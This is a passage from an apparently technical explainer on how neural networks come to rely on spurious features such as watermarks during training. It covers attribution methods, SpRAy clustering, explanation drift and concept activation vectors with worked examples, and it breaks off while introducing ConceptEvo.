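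**Separate units learned the two features.** With p = 0.9, some units put most of their weight on the spurious entries early in training and kept it there. Most of the units that later learned the core feature had not responded to the spurious feature at the start. Qiu and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a unit that has already learned the spurious feature receives no gradient towards the core entries.

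They found a similar division in the last layer of image networks. On Waterbirds, a benchmark that pairs waterbirds and landbirds with water and land backgrounds, a refitted final layer used 135 units to identify the bird and 72 to identify the background, with only 6 in common. These counts depend on the weight threshold for including a unit, so they are weaker evidence than the Boolean results.

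**The learning phases could overlap.** On parities, the network's answers first followed the spurious feature closely and then switched to the core feature, but on staircases it learned both at the same time. This matters for methods that assume an early checkpoint has learned only the spurious feature and use its output to find the minority group. Qiu and colleagues tested two such methods, including the one Yang and colleagues had developed from their theory. Both worked on parities, but on a harder staircase and on images that combined a cat or dog with a truck or car, they picked out examples that matched the true minority group poorly. The number of examples in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, never reached 0.5.

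At high values of p, the decoded correlation for the spurious feature stayed high long after the network had learned the core feature, even with a penalty on large weights. When p was about 0.6, the correlation declined.

The loss function helps explain the difference. Let γ_c and γ_s be what the core and spurious features contribute to the margin, and let p be the fraction of examples in the majority group. Majority examples have margin γ_c + γ_s and minority examples have margin γ_c − γ_s. When γ_c is zero, the loss is lowest at γ_s = log(p/(1 − p)), or 2.94 at p = 0.95. As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls. Qiu and colleagues write that it approaches zero, but setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a limit of half the starting value, which is 1.47 at p = 0.95 and 0.20 at p = 0.6. Removing the watermark can therefore change the network's score even when the network classifies every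 picture in both groups correctly.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, later proved part of this account without assuming that the network has separate parts. In their model, the core feature is a parity of two entries and the spurious feature is a single entry. They showed that weights on the spurious entry grow exponentially and then suppress the growth of the core feature. By the time the network would have learned the parity without the spurious feature, it classifies nearly every majority example correctly and nearly every minority example incorrectly.

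The proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as the examples get longer. In simulations with a large enough fixed minority share, weights on the spurious entry rose and then fell, and several units learned the core feature around step 500. In an idealised version with one unit, the core feature's growth rate is 2q(1 − q) × log((1 − q)/q), where q is the minority share. The rate is 0.28 at q = 5% and 0.09 at q = 1%, so the core feature grows about three times more slowly with the smaller share.

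### Representing a feature and using it

A network represents a feature if we can decode the feature from its internal units, which the decoded correlation measures. It uses the feature if its output depends on that feature. Representation and use can change separately, so a change in the network's answers may come from either.

| Event during training | Can the feature be decoded? | Effect of the feature on the output |
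|---|---|---|
| The network starts to represent the feature | Newly possible | May still be zero |
| A feature it already represents gains weight | Yes, before and after | Rises |
| A feature loses weight but stays represented | Yes, before and after | Falls |

Someone who sees only the network's answers can't easily tell these events apart. If a network starts to make mistakes on horses without a watermark, it may have just learned to detect watermarks, or it may have detected them for many epochs and only now given them weight. When those mistakes stop, the network may still represent the watermark, as Qiu and colleagues' networks still represented the spurious features at high p. Further training could then restore the watermark's influence without the network having to learn it again. The distinction also explains why retraining only the last layer can reduce an artefact bias. It changes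 the weight each feature gets, but not which features the earlier layers represent.

A network's reliance can also shift because it loses the core feature. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) separated this loss from the encoding of a spurious feature in image networks fine-tuned on data containing one. Earlier blocks of layers contributed most to encoding the spurious feature, while later blocks were responsible for forgetting the core one. Where the encoding occurred depended on the dataset and the network design, so the result gives no general rule about which layers to inspect.

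### The Breakout network

The network that learned to play the video game Breakout gives a more visual record of how reliance on features grows during training. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, scoring points for each brick destroyed. The network receives the last four frames and estimates the future reward for each possible action. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six copies of the network and saved 200 checkpoints of each, one epoch (100,000 weight updates) apart.

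The frames in the probe set came from a fully trained network's game, 500 from early in it and 500 from late in it. For each checkpoint, the researchers computed heatmaps of the chosen action's score and measured the relative relevance of three objects:

r = (relevance on the object / relevance in the whole frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

A value of 1 means the object's pixels matter as much as the average pixel. Dividing by the total relevance corrects for the higher rewards that better-trained networks predict, which would otherwise make every object seem to gain importance.

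The ball gained relevance first and the paddle a few epochs later. The ball's movement predicts an immediate gain or loss, whereas the paddle affects the score only after a delay. After about 40 to 50 epochs, the tunnel began to gain relevance. The tunnel is the gap that opens when the ball clears the bricks at either side of the wall, and a ball that gets through it bounces around above the wall and scores many points without the player's help. The tunnel's relevance rose until about epoch 80 and then stayed nearly constant.

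The networks responded to the ball and paddle before they could play even moderately well. Lapuschkin and colleagues infer from this that the early layers had learned to detect the moving objects while the later layers could not yet turn this information into a strategy. That is plausible, but the heatmaps don't test it directly. They divide up the network's output, so they can only show objects that already affect it. An object that the network represented but did not use would not appear in them, and finding it would require decoding the internal units.

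The network's design and training data also affected the timing. A version with one fewer convolutional layer began to rely on the ball and paddle about five epochs later. A version with only one layer after the convolutional layers relied on both objects very early but never came to rely on the tunnel. The network trained on a memory of its own past games. When that memory could hold 5 million game situations instead of 1 million, the shift to the tunnel came later and more abruptly, probably because clumsy early games stayed in the memory longer. The probe set stayed fixed, but the changing training data contributed to the changes in the weights.

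### Pretrained and large models

The small-network results apply only partly to pretrained models. These models often represent both the core and the spurious feature before fine-tuning begins, so the question is which one they come to rely on more. Qiu and colleagues compared image networks that started from ImageNet weights with networks that started from random weights. The pretrained networks relied on the spurious feature much less throughout training, and making that feature simpler or more strongly correlated with the label had little effect on them. On Waterbirds, the randomly initialized networks failed to learn the core feature, the bird, at all.

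Pretraining doesn't remove the problem. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks normally on Waterbirds, the networks reached an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 62.6% on the worst group. Majority and minority examples also became separable sooner in pretrained networks than in the network trained from scratch on the ImageNet subset, often within the first epoch or two. An engineer who saves one checkpoint per epoch during fine-tuning could therefore miss the point at which the bias appears.

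Reducing a network's reliance on a feature early in training may not prevent that reliance later. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) varied how reliably a texture predicted the label early in training. When the texture was less reliable early on, networks relied on it less or began relying on it later. But fine-tuning on data in which the texture predicted the label could quickly undo this benefit.

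In small language models, the spurious feature's influence can take longer to peak. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, fine-tuned DistilBERT and MiniLM for five epochs after adding a label-matching marker word to about 80% of the training examples. The marker's share of the attribution peaked around the third epoch, when DistilBERT's accuracy on ordinary film-review sentences was 88.0%, compared with its best of 89.9%. This peak shows when the explanation method assigned the marker the most importance, which may not be when the models relied on it most.

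Fine-tuning can also create a bias that barely affects accuracy. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) trained a language model on multiple-choice questions in which C was the right answer 75% of the time. Validation accuracy was only slightly lower than with training on balanced answers, but C's share of the model's wrong answers rose from roughly 30% to about 70%.

The clearest parallel in larger models is the gap between representing a feature and using it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models pairs of prompts that differed only in a word such as "not", and compared the scores for two candidate answers. Llama-3.1 scored the right answer higher for 95.2% of the positive prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones, which is about chance. Yet adding the negation shifted the relative scores in the right direction in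 97.4% of the pairs, though usually too weakly to change the answer.

The researchers traced the failures to attention modules in the later layers, which copy information from earlier words and were promoting answers associated with the negated word. When they restricted these modules to reading only the first and current words of the prompt, Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8%, the best result among all the layers they tried as a starting point. They did not retrain the model, so it must already have had the information it needed for the additional right answers. Zhou and colleagues also found that the shortcut emerged during pretraining, before anyone fine-tuned the models for a particular task.

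## Following attributions from checkpoint to checkpoint

The Breakout study followed a network's reliance on the ball, the paddle and the tunnel by adding up the relevance inside each object's pixels at every checkpoint. An engineer who wants to do the same for a watermark has to choose how to compute the relevance scores, which inputs to use, and how to summarise thousands of heatmaps. These choices affect which changes will be visible.

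### Three attribution methods

The gradient ∂f/∂x_i measures how fast the network's output f changes as input i changes. Multiplying it by the input's own value gives a simple attribution called gradient times input:

R_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

This assumes that the slope at the actual picture stays the same all the way down to x_i = 0, which is false if the output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1. But f is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and x gets no credit for the rise.

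Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

R_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in f. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). The method assumes that the baseline represents the absence of every feature. Engineers usually choose a black image, so a black watermark gets a score of zero because x_i − x′_i is zero for its pixels.

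Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the method behind the PASCAL and Breakout heatmaps. It starts from the output and passes the score back one layer at a time. If unit i has activation a_i and connects to unit j in the next layer with weight w_ij, it contributes z_ij = a_i × w_ij to that unit. The basic rule is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

LRP splits a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and assumes that this split fairly represents what the unit does. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

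The amount of computation matters when there are many checkpoints. One Breakout training run produced 200 checkpoints, each with heatmaps for 1,000 frames, or 200,000 heatmaps. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass per heatmap. Integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, so the same run would require 4 million to 60 million.

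### LRP on a network with two inputs

Suppose a tiny network has one input h for the horse and one input w for the watermark, and both equal 1 in a picture that contains both. Its two hidden units are ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

- a₁ = max(0, 3h + w) = 4
- a₂ = max(0, −h + 3w) = 2

At the first checkpoint, the output is f = a₁ + 0.5a₂ = 4 + 1 = 5, so a₁ gets a relevance of 4 and a₂ gets 1. The horse contributed 3 of the 4 units of activation in a₁, so it gets 3 of that relevance and the watermark gets 1. In a₂, the horse contributed −1 and the watermark 3, which sum to 2, so the horse gets −1/2 × 1 = −0.5 and the watermark gets 3/2 × 1 = 1.5. In total, the horse and the watermark each get 2.5.

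At the second checkpoint, the hidden units are unchanged and the output is still 5, but it is now computed as f = 0.5a₁ + 1.5a₂ = 2 + 3. The same steps attribute 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 to the horse and 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 to the watermark. The hidden units represent the watermark equally well at both checkpoints, and only the weight given to that information in the output has changed.

Gradient times input gives the same scores here. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that it always matches the basic rule (with a small term to avoid division by zero) when every nonlinear unit is a ReLU. Integrated gradients also agrees in this example, because both hidden units stay active all the way from a blank picture to the full one.

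Other versions of LRP give different numbers. For the Breakout network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version that shares a unit's relevance only among the inputs that raised its activation. The table compares this version with the basic rule and with the drop in output when one input is set to zero.

| Measure | Horse, first checkpoint | Watermark, first | Horse, second | Watermark, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
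| Basic LRP rule | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Positive contributions only | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Drop in output when removed | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 |

All three measures shift from the horse to the watermark, but neither version of LRP matches the effect of removal for both inputs. Attributions are only estimates of reliance. The two versions also give different results, so an engineer who changed the LRP rule between checkpoints could mistake the effect of the new rule for a change in the network.

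A change in the weights can have a similar effect. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LRP can give different scores to two networks that return the same output for every input. This does not apply in the special case that Ancona and colleagues identified.

In Breakout, Lapuschkin and colleagues could see the shift to tunnel-building with LRP, but not when they repeated the analysis with the size of the gradient. The gradient was largest around the ball, at places where moving the ball would change the predicted reward most, and it gave no weight to the tunnel in any of the six networks.

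### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Adding up relevance inside a region works only if someone already knows where to look. To find unknown strategies, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size. The researchers used a grid of 20 × 20 and got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
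3. Build a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to its k most similar neighbours, where k is the logarithm of the number of heatmaps.
4. Use the graph's eigenvectors to divide the heatmaps into clusters.
5. Have a person look at examples from each cluster and decide what the classifier was using.

The fourth step uses the graph's Laplacian, L = D − W. Here W is a table with W_ij = 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and D is a table with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector of L is a list v of numbers, one per heatmap, that L multiplies by a single factor, the eigenvalue. Because v·Lv equals the sum of (v_i − v_j)² over all links, an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue gives linked heatmaps nearly the same number and can be used to tell groups apart.

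For example, suppose four heatmaps have a link of strength 1 between the first two, another of strength 1 between the last two, and a weak link of strength 0.1 between the second and third. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, indicates two clusters. The second eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.905, −0.905, −1), and its signs separate the first two heatmaps from the last two. Without the weak link, the first two eigenvalues would both be zero.

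Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian so that they could compare classes of different sizes. For the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" heatmaps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and fourth, and the researchers identified four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, and one on hurdles. The other two relied on the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones, probably because shrinking every heatmap to a square distorts the two shapes differently. For the neural network's heatmaps of the same pictures, and for the pictures themselves, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single connected group. The separate clusters therefore came from the Fisher-vector classifier, not from obvious differences between the photographs.

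SpRAy flagged "horse", "boat" and "aeroplane", none of which stood out when the researchers compared the two models' scores. It revealed the padding artefact in "aeroplane", which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

Inspecting eigenvalues by eye is impractical for a dataset with 1,000 classes, such as ImageNet. Anders and colleagues therefore added a score for each class that compares the spread between clusters of heatmaps with the spread within them, averaged over several clusterings. A high score marks a class for manual inspection, but it does not show that anything is wrong, since a classifier may have several legitimate ways to recognise an object.

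Artefacts that overlap with the object need another adjustment. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that a colour cast and a background texture can cover the same pixels, which makes their heatmaps hard to tell apart. The network's deeper layers often represent such features in separate units, so clustering relevance scores from those layers can separate them. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, SpRAy had trouble with complex features and very small groups.

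### Clusters that appear or vanish

The PASCAL analysis compared two kinds of model, but the same procedure works for two checkpoints of one network. The engineer uses the same attribution method to compute heatmaps for the same pictures at both checkpoints, then runs SpRAy on each set of heatmaps.

Suppose the probe set has 1,000 horse pictures, of which 200 carry a watermark. The heatmaps from the earlier checkpoint form one cluster. Those from the later checkpoint form two, and the smaller one contains the heatmaps of 180 watermarked pictures, with relevance concentrated on the watermark. This suggests that the network began relying on the watermark between the checkpoints. If the small cluster instead appears at the earlier checkpoint and is gone by the later one, the network may have stopped relying on the watermark.

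Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so "cluster 2" at one checkpoint may not match "cluster 2" at the next. The engineer has to match clusters by the pictures they contain, or can instead put all 2,000 heatmaps into one graph, with two heatmaps per picture. If a picture's two heatmaps fall in different clusters, the explanation of that picture has changed. The engineer should first divide each heatmap by the sum of its absolute relevance values, because outputs often grow during training and the difference in magnitude alone could otherwise separate the checkpoints.

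A cluster can also be too small to appear. With 1,000 heatmaps, k is about 7. If only five pictures carry the watermark, each has at most four watermarked neighbours, so at least three of its seven links go to other pictures. The five can't form a separate group, however heavily the network relies on the watermark.

The last step, human inspection, matters because features often occur together. Both PASCAL models detected more of the horses when the picture contained hurdles, but only the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles. The network's heatmaps were concentrated on the horse, photographed head-on in mid-jump, and on the rider's knees. If a later checkpoint improved on hurdle pictures, the score alone would not show which strategy had caused the improvement.

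### Choosing the probe set

The probe set has to stay the same at every checkpoint. In Breakout, for example, an early network playing its own game would probably never dig a tunnel, so there would be no tunnel pixels whose relevance we could measure.

The set of examples being averaged can also change because the network's predictions change. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) computes gradients at every epoch for a network that sorts curves from number theory into two classes, using inputs indexed by prime numbers. The pattern was noise at epoch 1 and was concentrated on the small primes by epoch 7. But each average covers the held-out curves that the network assigns to a class at that epoch, so the groups can change between epochs. Averaging by true label would keep them fixed. The changing groups probably don't explain a change as large as the one from noise to a clear pattern, but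 they could explain a subtler one.

The probe set also has to contain the artefact. In the two-input network, a picture of a horse without a watermark has h = 1 and w = 0. The second hidden unit is then off, and the output is 3 at the first checkpoint and 1.5 at the second. The horse gets 100% of the relevance at both checkpoints, so the two explanations are identical as shares of the total, although the network has come to rely largely on the watermark.

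Delzer and Bender likewise point out that explanations inspected one heatmap at a time can look valid simply because the inputs lack the artefact. If 1% of the pictures carry a watermark and an engineer looks at 50 chosen at random, the chance of seeing none is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A probe set for a suspected artefact should therefore include far more examples of it than a random sample would. Some of these examples should come from other classes, so that the engineer can see whether the network treats the watermark as evidence for "horse" when there is no horse. For an artefact nobody suspects, the best an engineer can do is use a large probe set from the training source.

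### Explanation drift

SpRAy requires someone to look at the clusters. Dhayalkar instead reduces the change between two consecutive checkpoints to one number, called explanation drift. The inputs are sentences, and each word or piece of a word (a token) gets an attribution E_j. The first step turns the attributions for a sentence into shares:

share_j = |E_j| / (Σ_k |E_k| + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The drift for one sentence x at epoch t is

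d_t(x) = 1 − ρ(shares at epoch t, shares at epoch t − 1)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both epochs put the tokens in the same order of importance and −1 if the order is reversed. The drift D_t for the epoch is the average over the probe set.

Suppose that a four-token sentence in the probe set includes a planted marker that matches the label:

| Token | Share at epoch 2 | Share at epoch 3 | Share at epoch 4 |
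|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| film | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| a | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| marker | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

From epoch 2 to epoch 3, the marker moves from fourth place to first and every other token moves down one. The rank correlation is −0.2, so the drift is 1.2. From epoch 3 to epoch 4, the marker's share rises by another 30 points, but the order stays the same, so the drift is zero. Rank-based drift cannot detect growing reliance on a token that already ranks first.

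Dhayalkar ran two experiments with DistilBERT and MiniLM, one on ordinary training data and the other with markers planted in 80% of the training examples. Both used SST-2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and QNLI, which involves classifying whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Each model trained for five epochs with three random seeds. Dhayalkar computed attributions as gradient times input for the correct label, using a probe set of 500 validation examples without markers.

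In the planted-marker experiment, Dhayalkar measured the marker's average share of the attribution on 200 training examples that contained it. This share peaked around the third epoch, which is the direct evidence about the shortcut. The drift curve was computed from unmarked validation examples, so it could reflect the shortcut only indirectly, through changes in how the model ranked the other words.

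### The stabilization point

Drift fell early in training. To mark when it has settled, Dhayalkar defines the "Reasoning Stabilization Point" as the first epoch t at which the average of D_t and the next w − 1 drift values is no greater than a threshold. In the experiments, w was 2 and the threshold was the median of all the drift values in the run. The stabilization point was epoch 3 for both models, both tasks and all seeds, with or without the marker.

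Such agreement follows from the arithmetic whenever drift falls steadily, so it is not a finding. Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ > D₃ > D₄ > D₅. The threshold is their median, which is the average of the middle two, (D₃ + D₄)/2.

- At epoch 2 the rule tests (D₂ + D₃)/2. This is above the threshold, because D₂ is greater than D₄.
- At epoch 3 it tests (D₃ + D₄)/2. This is the threshold itself, so the test succeeds.

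The size of the drift makes no difference:

| Drift values D₂ to D₅ | Threshold | Average at epoch 2 | Average at epoch 3 | Stabilization point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Epoch 3 |
| 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 | 0.885 | 0.895 | 0.885 | Epoch 3 |

In the second row, the explanations change almost as much at the end as at the start, but the rule still returns epoch 3. For longer runs with an odd number of epochs and steadily falling drift, it returns the middle epoch, such as 5 out of 9 or 11 out of 21. The stabilization point then depends on how long the engineer trained the network, not on when the explanations settled. A threshold fixed before training would avoid this.

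The rule also does not check that drift stays low afterwards. It uses two values, so it would miss a large change in the final epochs if an earlier pair had already met the threshold.

Even with a better threshold, measuring once per epoch can miss important changes. D₂ compares the first epoch with the second, so nothing measures the change between the original model and the first epoch. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, one group of image networks output the class suggested by the texture 6.8% of the time before its final fine-tuning stage, and 82.7% of the time after one epoch on data in which texture predicted the label. A drift curve that began at the second epoch would miss this rise, and the model could already rely on the shortcut by then. Saving the weights before fine-tuning and several times during the first epoch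 would help.

Dhayalkar suggests that the point at which explanations stabilize could guide the choice of checkpoint. In the planted-marker experiment, however, that point fell close to the epoch at which the marker's share was highest, so an engineer following the rule would have kept a checkpoint whose explanations gave the marker nearly its greatest weight. Stable explanations may reflect a persistent bias as easily as an understanding of the task.

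### Accuracy with and without the marker

According to Dhayalkar, validation accuracy stayed high and so did not reveal the marker's peak, but comparing the two experiments gives a different impression. The figures below show percent accuracy on validation data without markers, averaged over three seeds.

| Model and task | Epoch 3, trained without marker | Epoch 3, trained with marker | Difference | Best epoch, without | Best epoch, with | Difference |
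|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 90.21 | 88.03 | −2.18 | 91.21 | 89.87 | −1.34 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.08 | 83.51 | −4.57 | 88.91 | 84.56 | −4.35 |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 91.40 | 89.68 | −1.72 | 92.09 | 90.63 | −1.46 |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.16 | 88.55 | −2.61 | 91.39 | 88.82 | −2.57 |

Accuracy was roughly 1.5 to 4.5 points lower with the marker in every case. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.81 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The validation sentences had no markers that could mislead the models, so the lower scores suggest that the models had learned less from the sentences themselves. This is expected when a marker supplies the answer in 80% of the training examples.

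The shortcut showed up in accuracy only when two runs were compared. An 88% score on film reviews looks normal unless one knows that the same model reaches 90% when trained without the marker. In practice, engineers can rarely make this comparison, because they can't remove an artefact they don't know about and train a second model without it.

The validation data were also unusually helpful. If they had come from the same source as the training data, about 80% of the sentences would have carried the marker, and accuracy on them would probably have gone up. The experiment did not include that test, so it cannot show how well drift performs when accuracy is most misleading. It also did not include data from another source, so it cannot show whether checkpoints with stable explanations perform better on new data.

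### Telling which way the change went

Drift measures how much the explanations changed but not whether the network moved towards an artefact or away from it, because swapping the two checkpoints leaves the rank correlation the same. In the four-token example, the drift is 1.2 whether the marker rises from last place to first or falls from first to last. A peak in the curve could therefore mean that the network acquired a bias, overcame one, or switched harmlessly between two legitimate features.

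Taking absolute values also removes the sign of each attribution, so a word that was strong evidence for "positive" at one epoch and equally strong evidence against it at the next would keep the same share.

Cosine similarity, another way to compare explanations, has the same limitation. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) averages attributions over its inputs at each checkpoint and computes the cosine similarity between consecutive averages. For a forecasting network, the similarity stayed between 0.80 and 0.98 for most of training. Averaging first can also hide changes, because opposite changes on different inputs can cancel out.

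A signed difference preserves the direction of each change. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) subtracts each feature's attribution in one version of a model from its attribution in the next: Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x). For the two-input network with the basic LRP rule, this gives −2.5 for the horse and +2.5 for the watermark. The differences sum to zero because the output was 5 at both checkpoints, so the change is purely a transfer of attribution from the horse to the watermark.

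Pixel-by-pixel differences are hard to average when the artefact's position varies from picture to picture. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) assigns each location in a picture to one of a set of recurring visual patterns, called prototypes. The method then averages the heatmap within each pattern and records how that average changes between checkpoints. If one pattern corresponded to watermarks, an increase in its average would show that attribution had shifted towards the watermark, wherever it appeared. A person would still have to recognise what the pattern was.

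When an artefact is hard to outline, such as a scanner's colour cast, a second model can provide the reference. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by importance to the model under test and compares this ranking with that of a classifier trained to recognise a sensitive attribute. If the model under test uses the attribute as a shortcut, the two rankings should be similar. An engineer who knows which scanner produced each image could train such a classifier to recognise the scanner and repeat the comparison at every checkpoint. A rising correlation between the rankings would suggest that the network's bias was growing, and a falling one that it was shrinking. The comparison is least informative when the scanner's traces are strongest in the same region as the disease, because a model that relied only on the disease would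 then produce a similar ranking.

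## Comparing the concepts learned by two image models

A heatmap shows which pixels contributed to an output, but not what the network detected there. Relevance on a horse's flank could come from its shape, its coat or the colour cast of the photograph. Comparing the concepts learned by two checkpoints can distinguish between these possibilities, but only after an engineer has worked out which features in one checkpoint correspond to which in the other.

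The two-input network from the heatmap examples shows why. Its hidden unit a₁ responds mainly to the horse, and a₂ mainly to the watermark. If we swap the two units along with their output weights, the network still gives the same output for every picture. But someone who compared the first unit before and after the swap would conclude that it had switched from horses to watermarks.

A unit, or a direction in the space of activations, may not represent the same concept in two networks. This is called the alignment problem. Nothing makes separately trained networks represent a concept in the same unit or direction. Within one training run, the units keep their positions, but what they respond to can change. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit that responded to dark backgrounds early in training, then to dark-eyed circles, and finally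 to heads with a dark eye.

Features can also move between layers. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) tracked features through 300 epochs and found that many became easiest to detect in an earlier layer than before. Where this movement was strongest, features shifted by an average of about 2.5 of the network's 12 layers.

### Sensitivity to a named concept

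An engineer who already suspects a watermark can locate that concept afresh at every checkpoint. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which make this possible with a set of example pictures:

1. Choose a layer and record its activations a(x) for pictures with the watermark and pictures without it.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. Its weights form a vector v that points towards the watermarked pictures.
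3. Calculate how fast the output changes as the activations move along v.

If f is the part of the network after the chosen layer, the sensitivity for picture x is

S(x) = ∇f(a(x)) · v

The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of pictures for which S(x) is positive. A score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has little influence.

In the two-input network, a horse picture with the watermark has hidden activations (4, 2), and one without it has (3, 0). The simplest watermark direction is the difference, (1, 2). The output weights are (1, 0.5) at the first checkpoint and (0.5, 1.5) at the second.

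| Concept | Direction | Sensitivity, first checkpoint | Sensitivity, second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | (1, 2) | 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 3.5 |
| Horse | (3, −1) | 1 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 3 − 1.5 × 1 = 0 |

These numbers exactly equal the drops in output when we remove the watermark or the horse, because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. In a deeper network, the slope changes as we remove either one, so sensitivity only approximates the drop.

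The TCAV score would not show the model's growing reliance on the watermark. The model's sensitivity to the watermark is positive for every picture tested at both checkpoints, so the score is 100% both times. Recording the size of the sensitivity as well as its sign would let an engineer follow a growing bias.

The choice of example pictures matters just as much. Suppose the engineer compares watermarked horses with unmarked pictures of empty fields, whose activations are (0, 0). The direction is then (4, 2), a mixture of horse and watermark. Its sensitivity is 5 at both checkpoints, so the measurement doesn't show the shift from one to the other. Comparing each picture with an edited copy of itself avoids this problem.

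The classifier in the second step can cause errors of its own. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, point out that a classifier's weights are chosen to separate two sets of pictures, which is not the same as describing how the concept changes the activations. The classifier gives less weight to units that vary for unrelated reasons. Their alternative uses the covariance between the activations and a label t, which is 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for the others:

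v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

With these labels, v is simply the difference between the two sets' average activations.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose the watermark raises two units by 1 each and the output is the first unit minus the second, so the watermark has no effect on the output. The covariance method gives the direction (1, 1) and a sensitivity of 1 − 1 = 0. If unrelated variation in the two units is independent, a least-squares classifier divides each component by that unit's variance. When both variances are 1, it also gives (1, 1). But if the second unit's variance rises to 4 at a later checkpoint, the direction becomes (1, 0.25) and the sensitivity becomes 0.75. An engineer using the classifier would then report that the network had acquired a bias, even though the watermark still has no effect on the output.

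Pahde and colleagues tested the covariance-based and classifier-based methods on networks where they could measure the true direction by adding or removing a concept. In one case, they put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-lesion dataset. Across three datasets, the covariance-based direction was closer to the true one than the classifier-based direction in every convolutional layer of the VGG16 network. They also used artificial pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the wings or beak, defined each species, so a network had to use that part to identify the species correctly. The covariance-based TCAV scores showed the strongest possible influence in all three network designs tested, while the classifier-based scores did so in only one.

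Classifier-based vectors were better at separating pictures that contained a concept from pictures that did not. They are therefore a reasonable choice for checking whether a network represents a watermark, but a poorer choice for measuring how much the network's output depends on the watermark.

### Relevance through chosen units

Concept activation vectors give a number for each concept but no heatmap. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) combines the two kinds of information. The method, CRP, works like LRP but lets relevance flow back only through chosen units:

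R_i = Σ_j δ_j × (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

Here δ_j is 1 if unit j is chosen and 0 otherwise. The rest of the formula is the basic LRP rule. Applying the full formula once for each hidden unit of the two-input network splits the earlier heatmap into two.

| Chosen unit | Horse, first checkpoint | Watermark, first | Horse, second | Watermark, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ only | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
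| a₂ only | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |

The last row is the ordinary heatmap, and the other rows show where its change comes from. Each unit's relevance splits between the horse and the watermark in the same proportions at both checkpoints, but a₂'s total relevance rises from 1 to 3.

In a real network, we first have to confirm that a₂ represents the same concept at both checkpoints. One way is to inspect the images for which a unit has the most relevance, but this is slow with thousands of units.

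### Tracking units with ConceptEvo

Park and colleagues automated the matching in a system called ConceptEvo. It rests on the idea that two units probably detect the same thing if the same pictures activate them most strongly. It has four steps:

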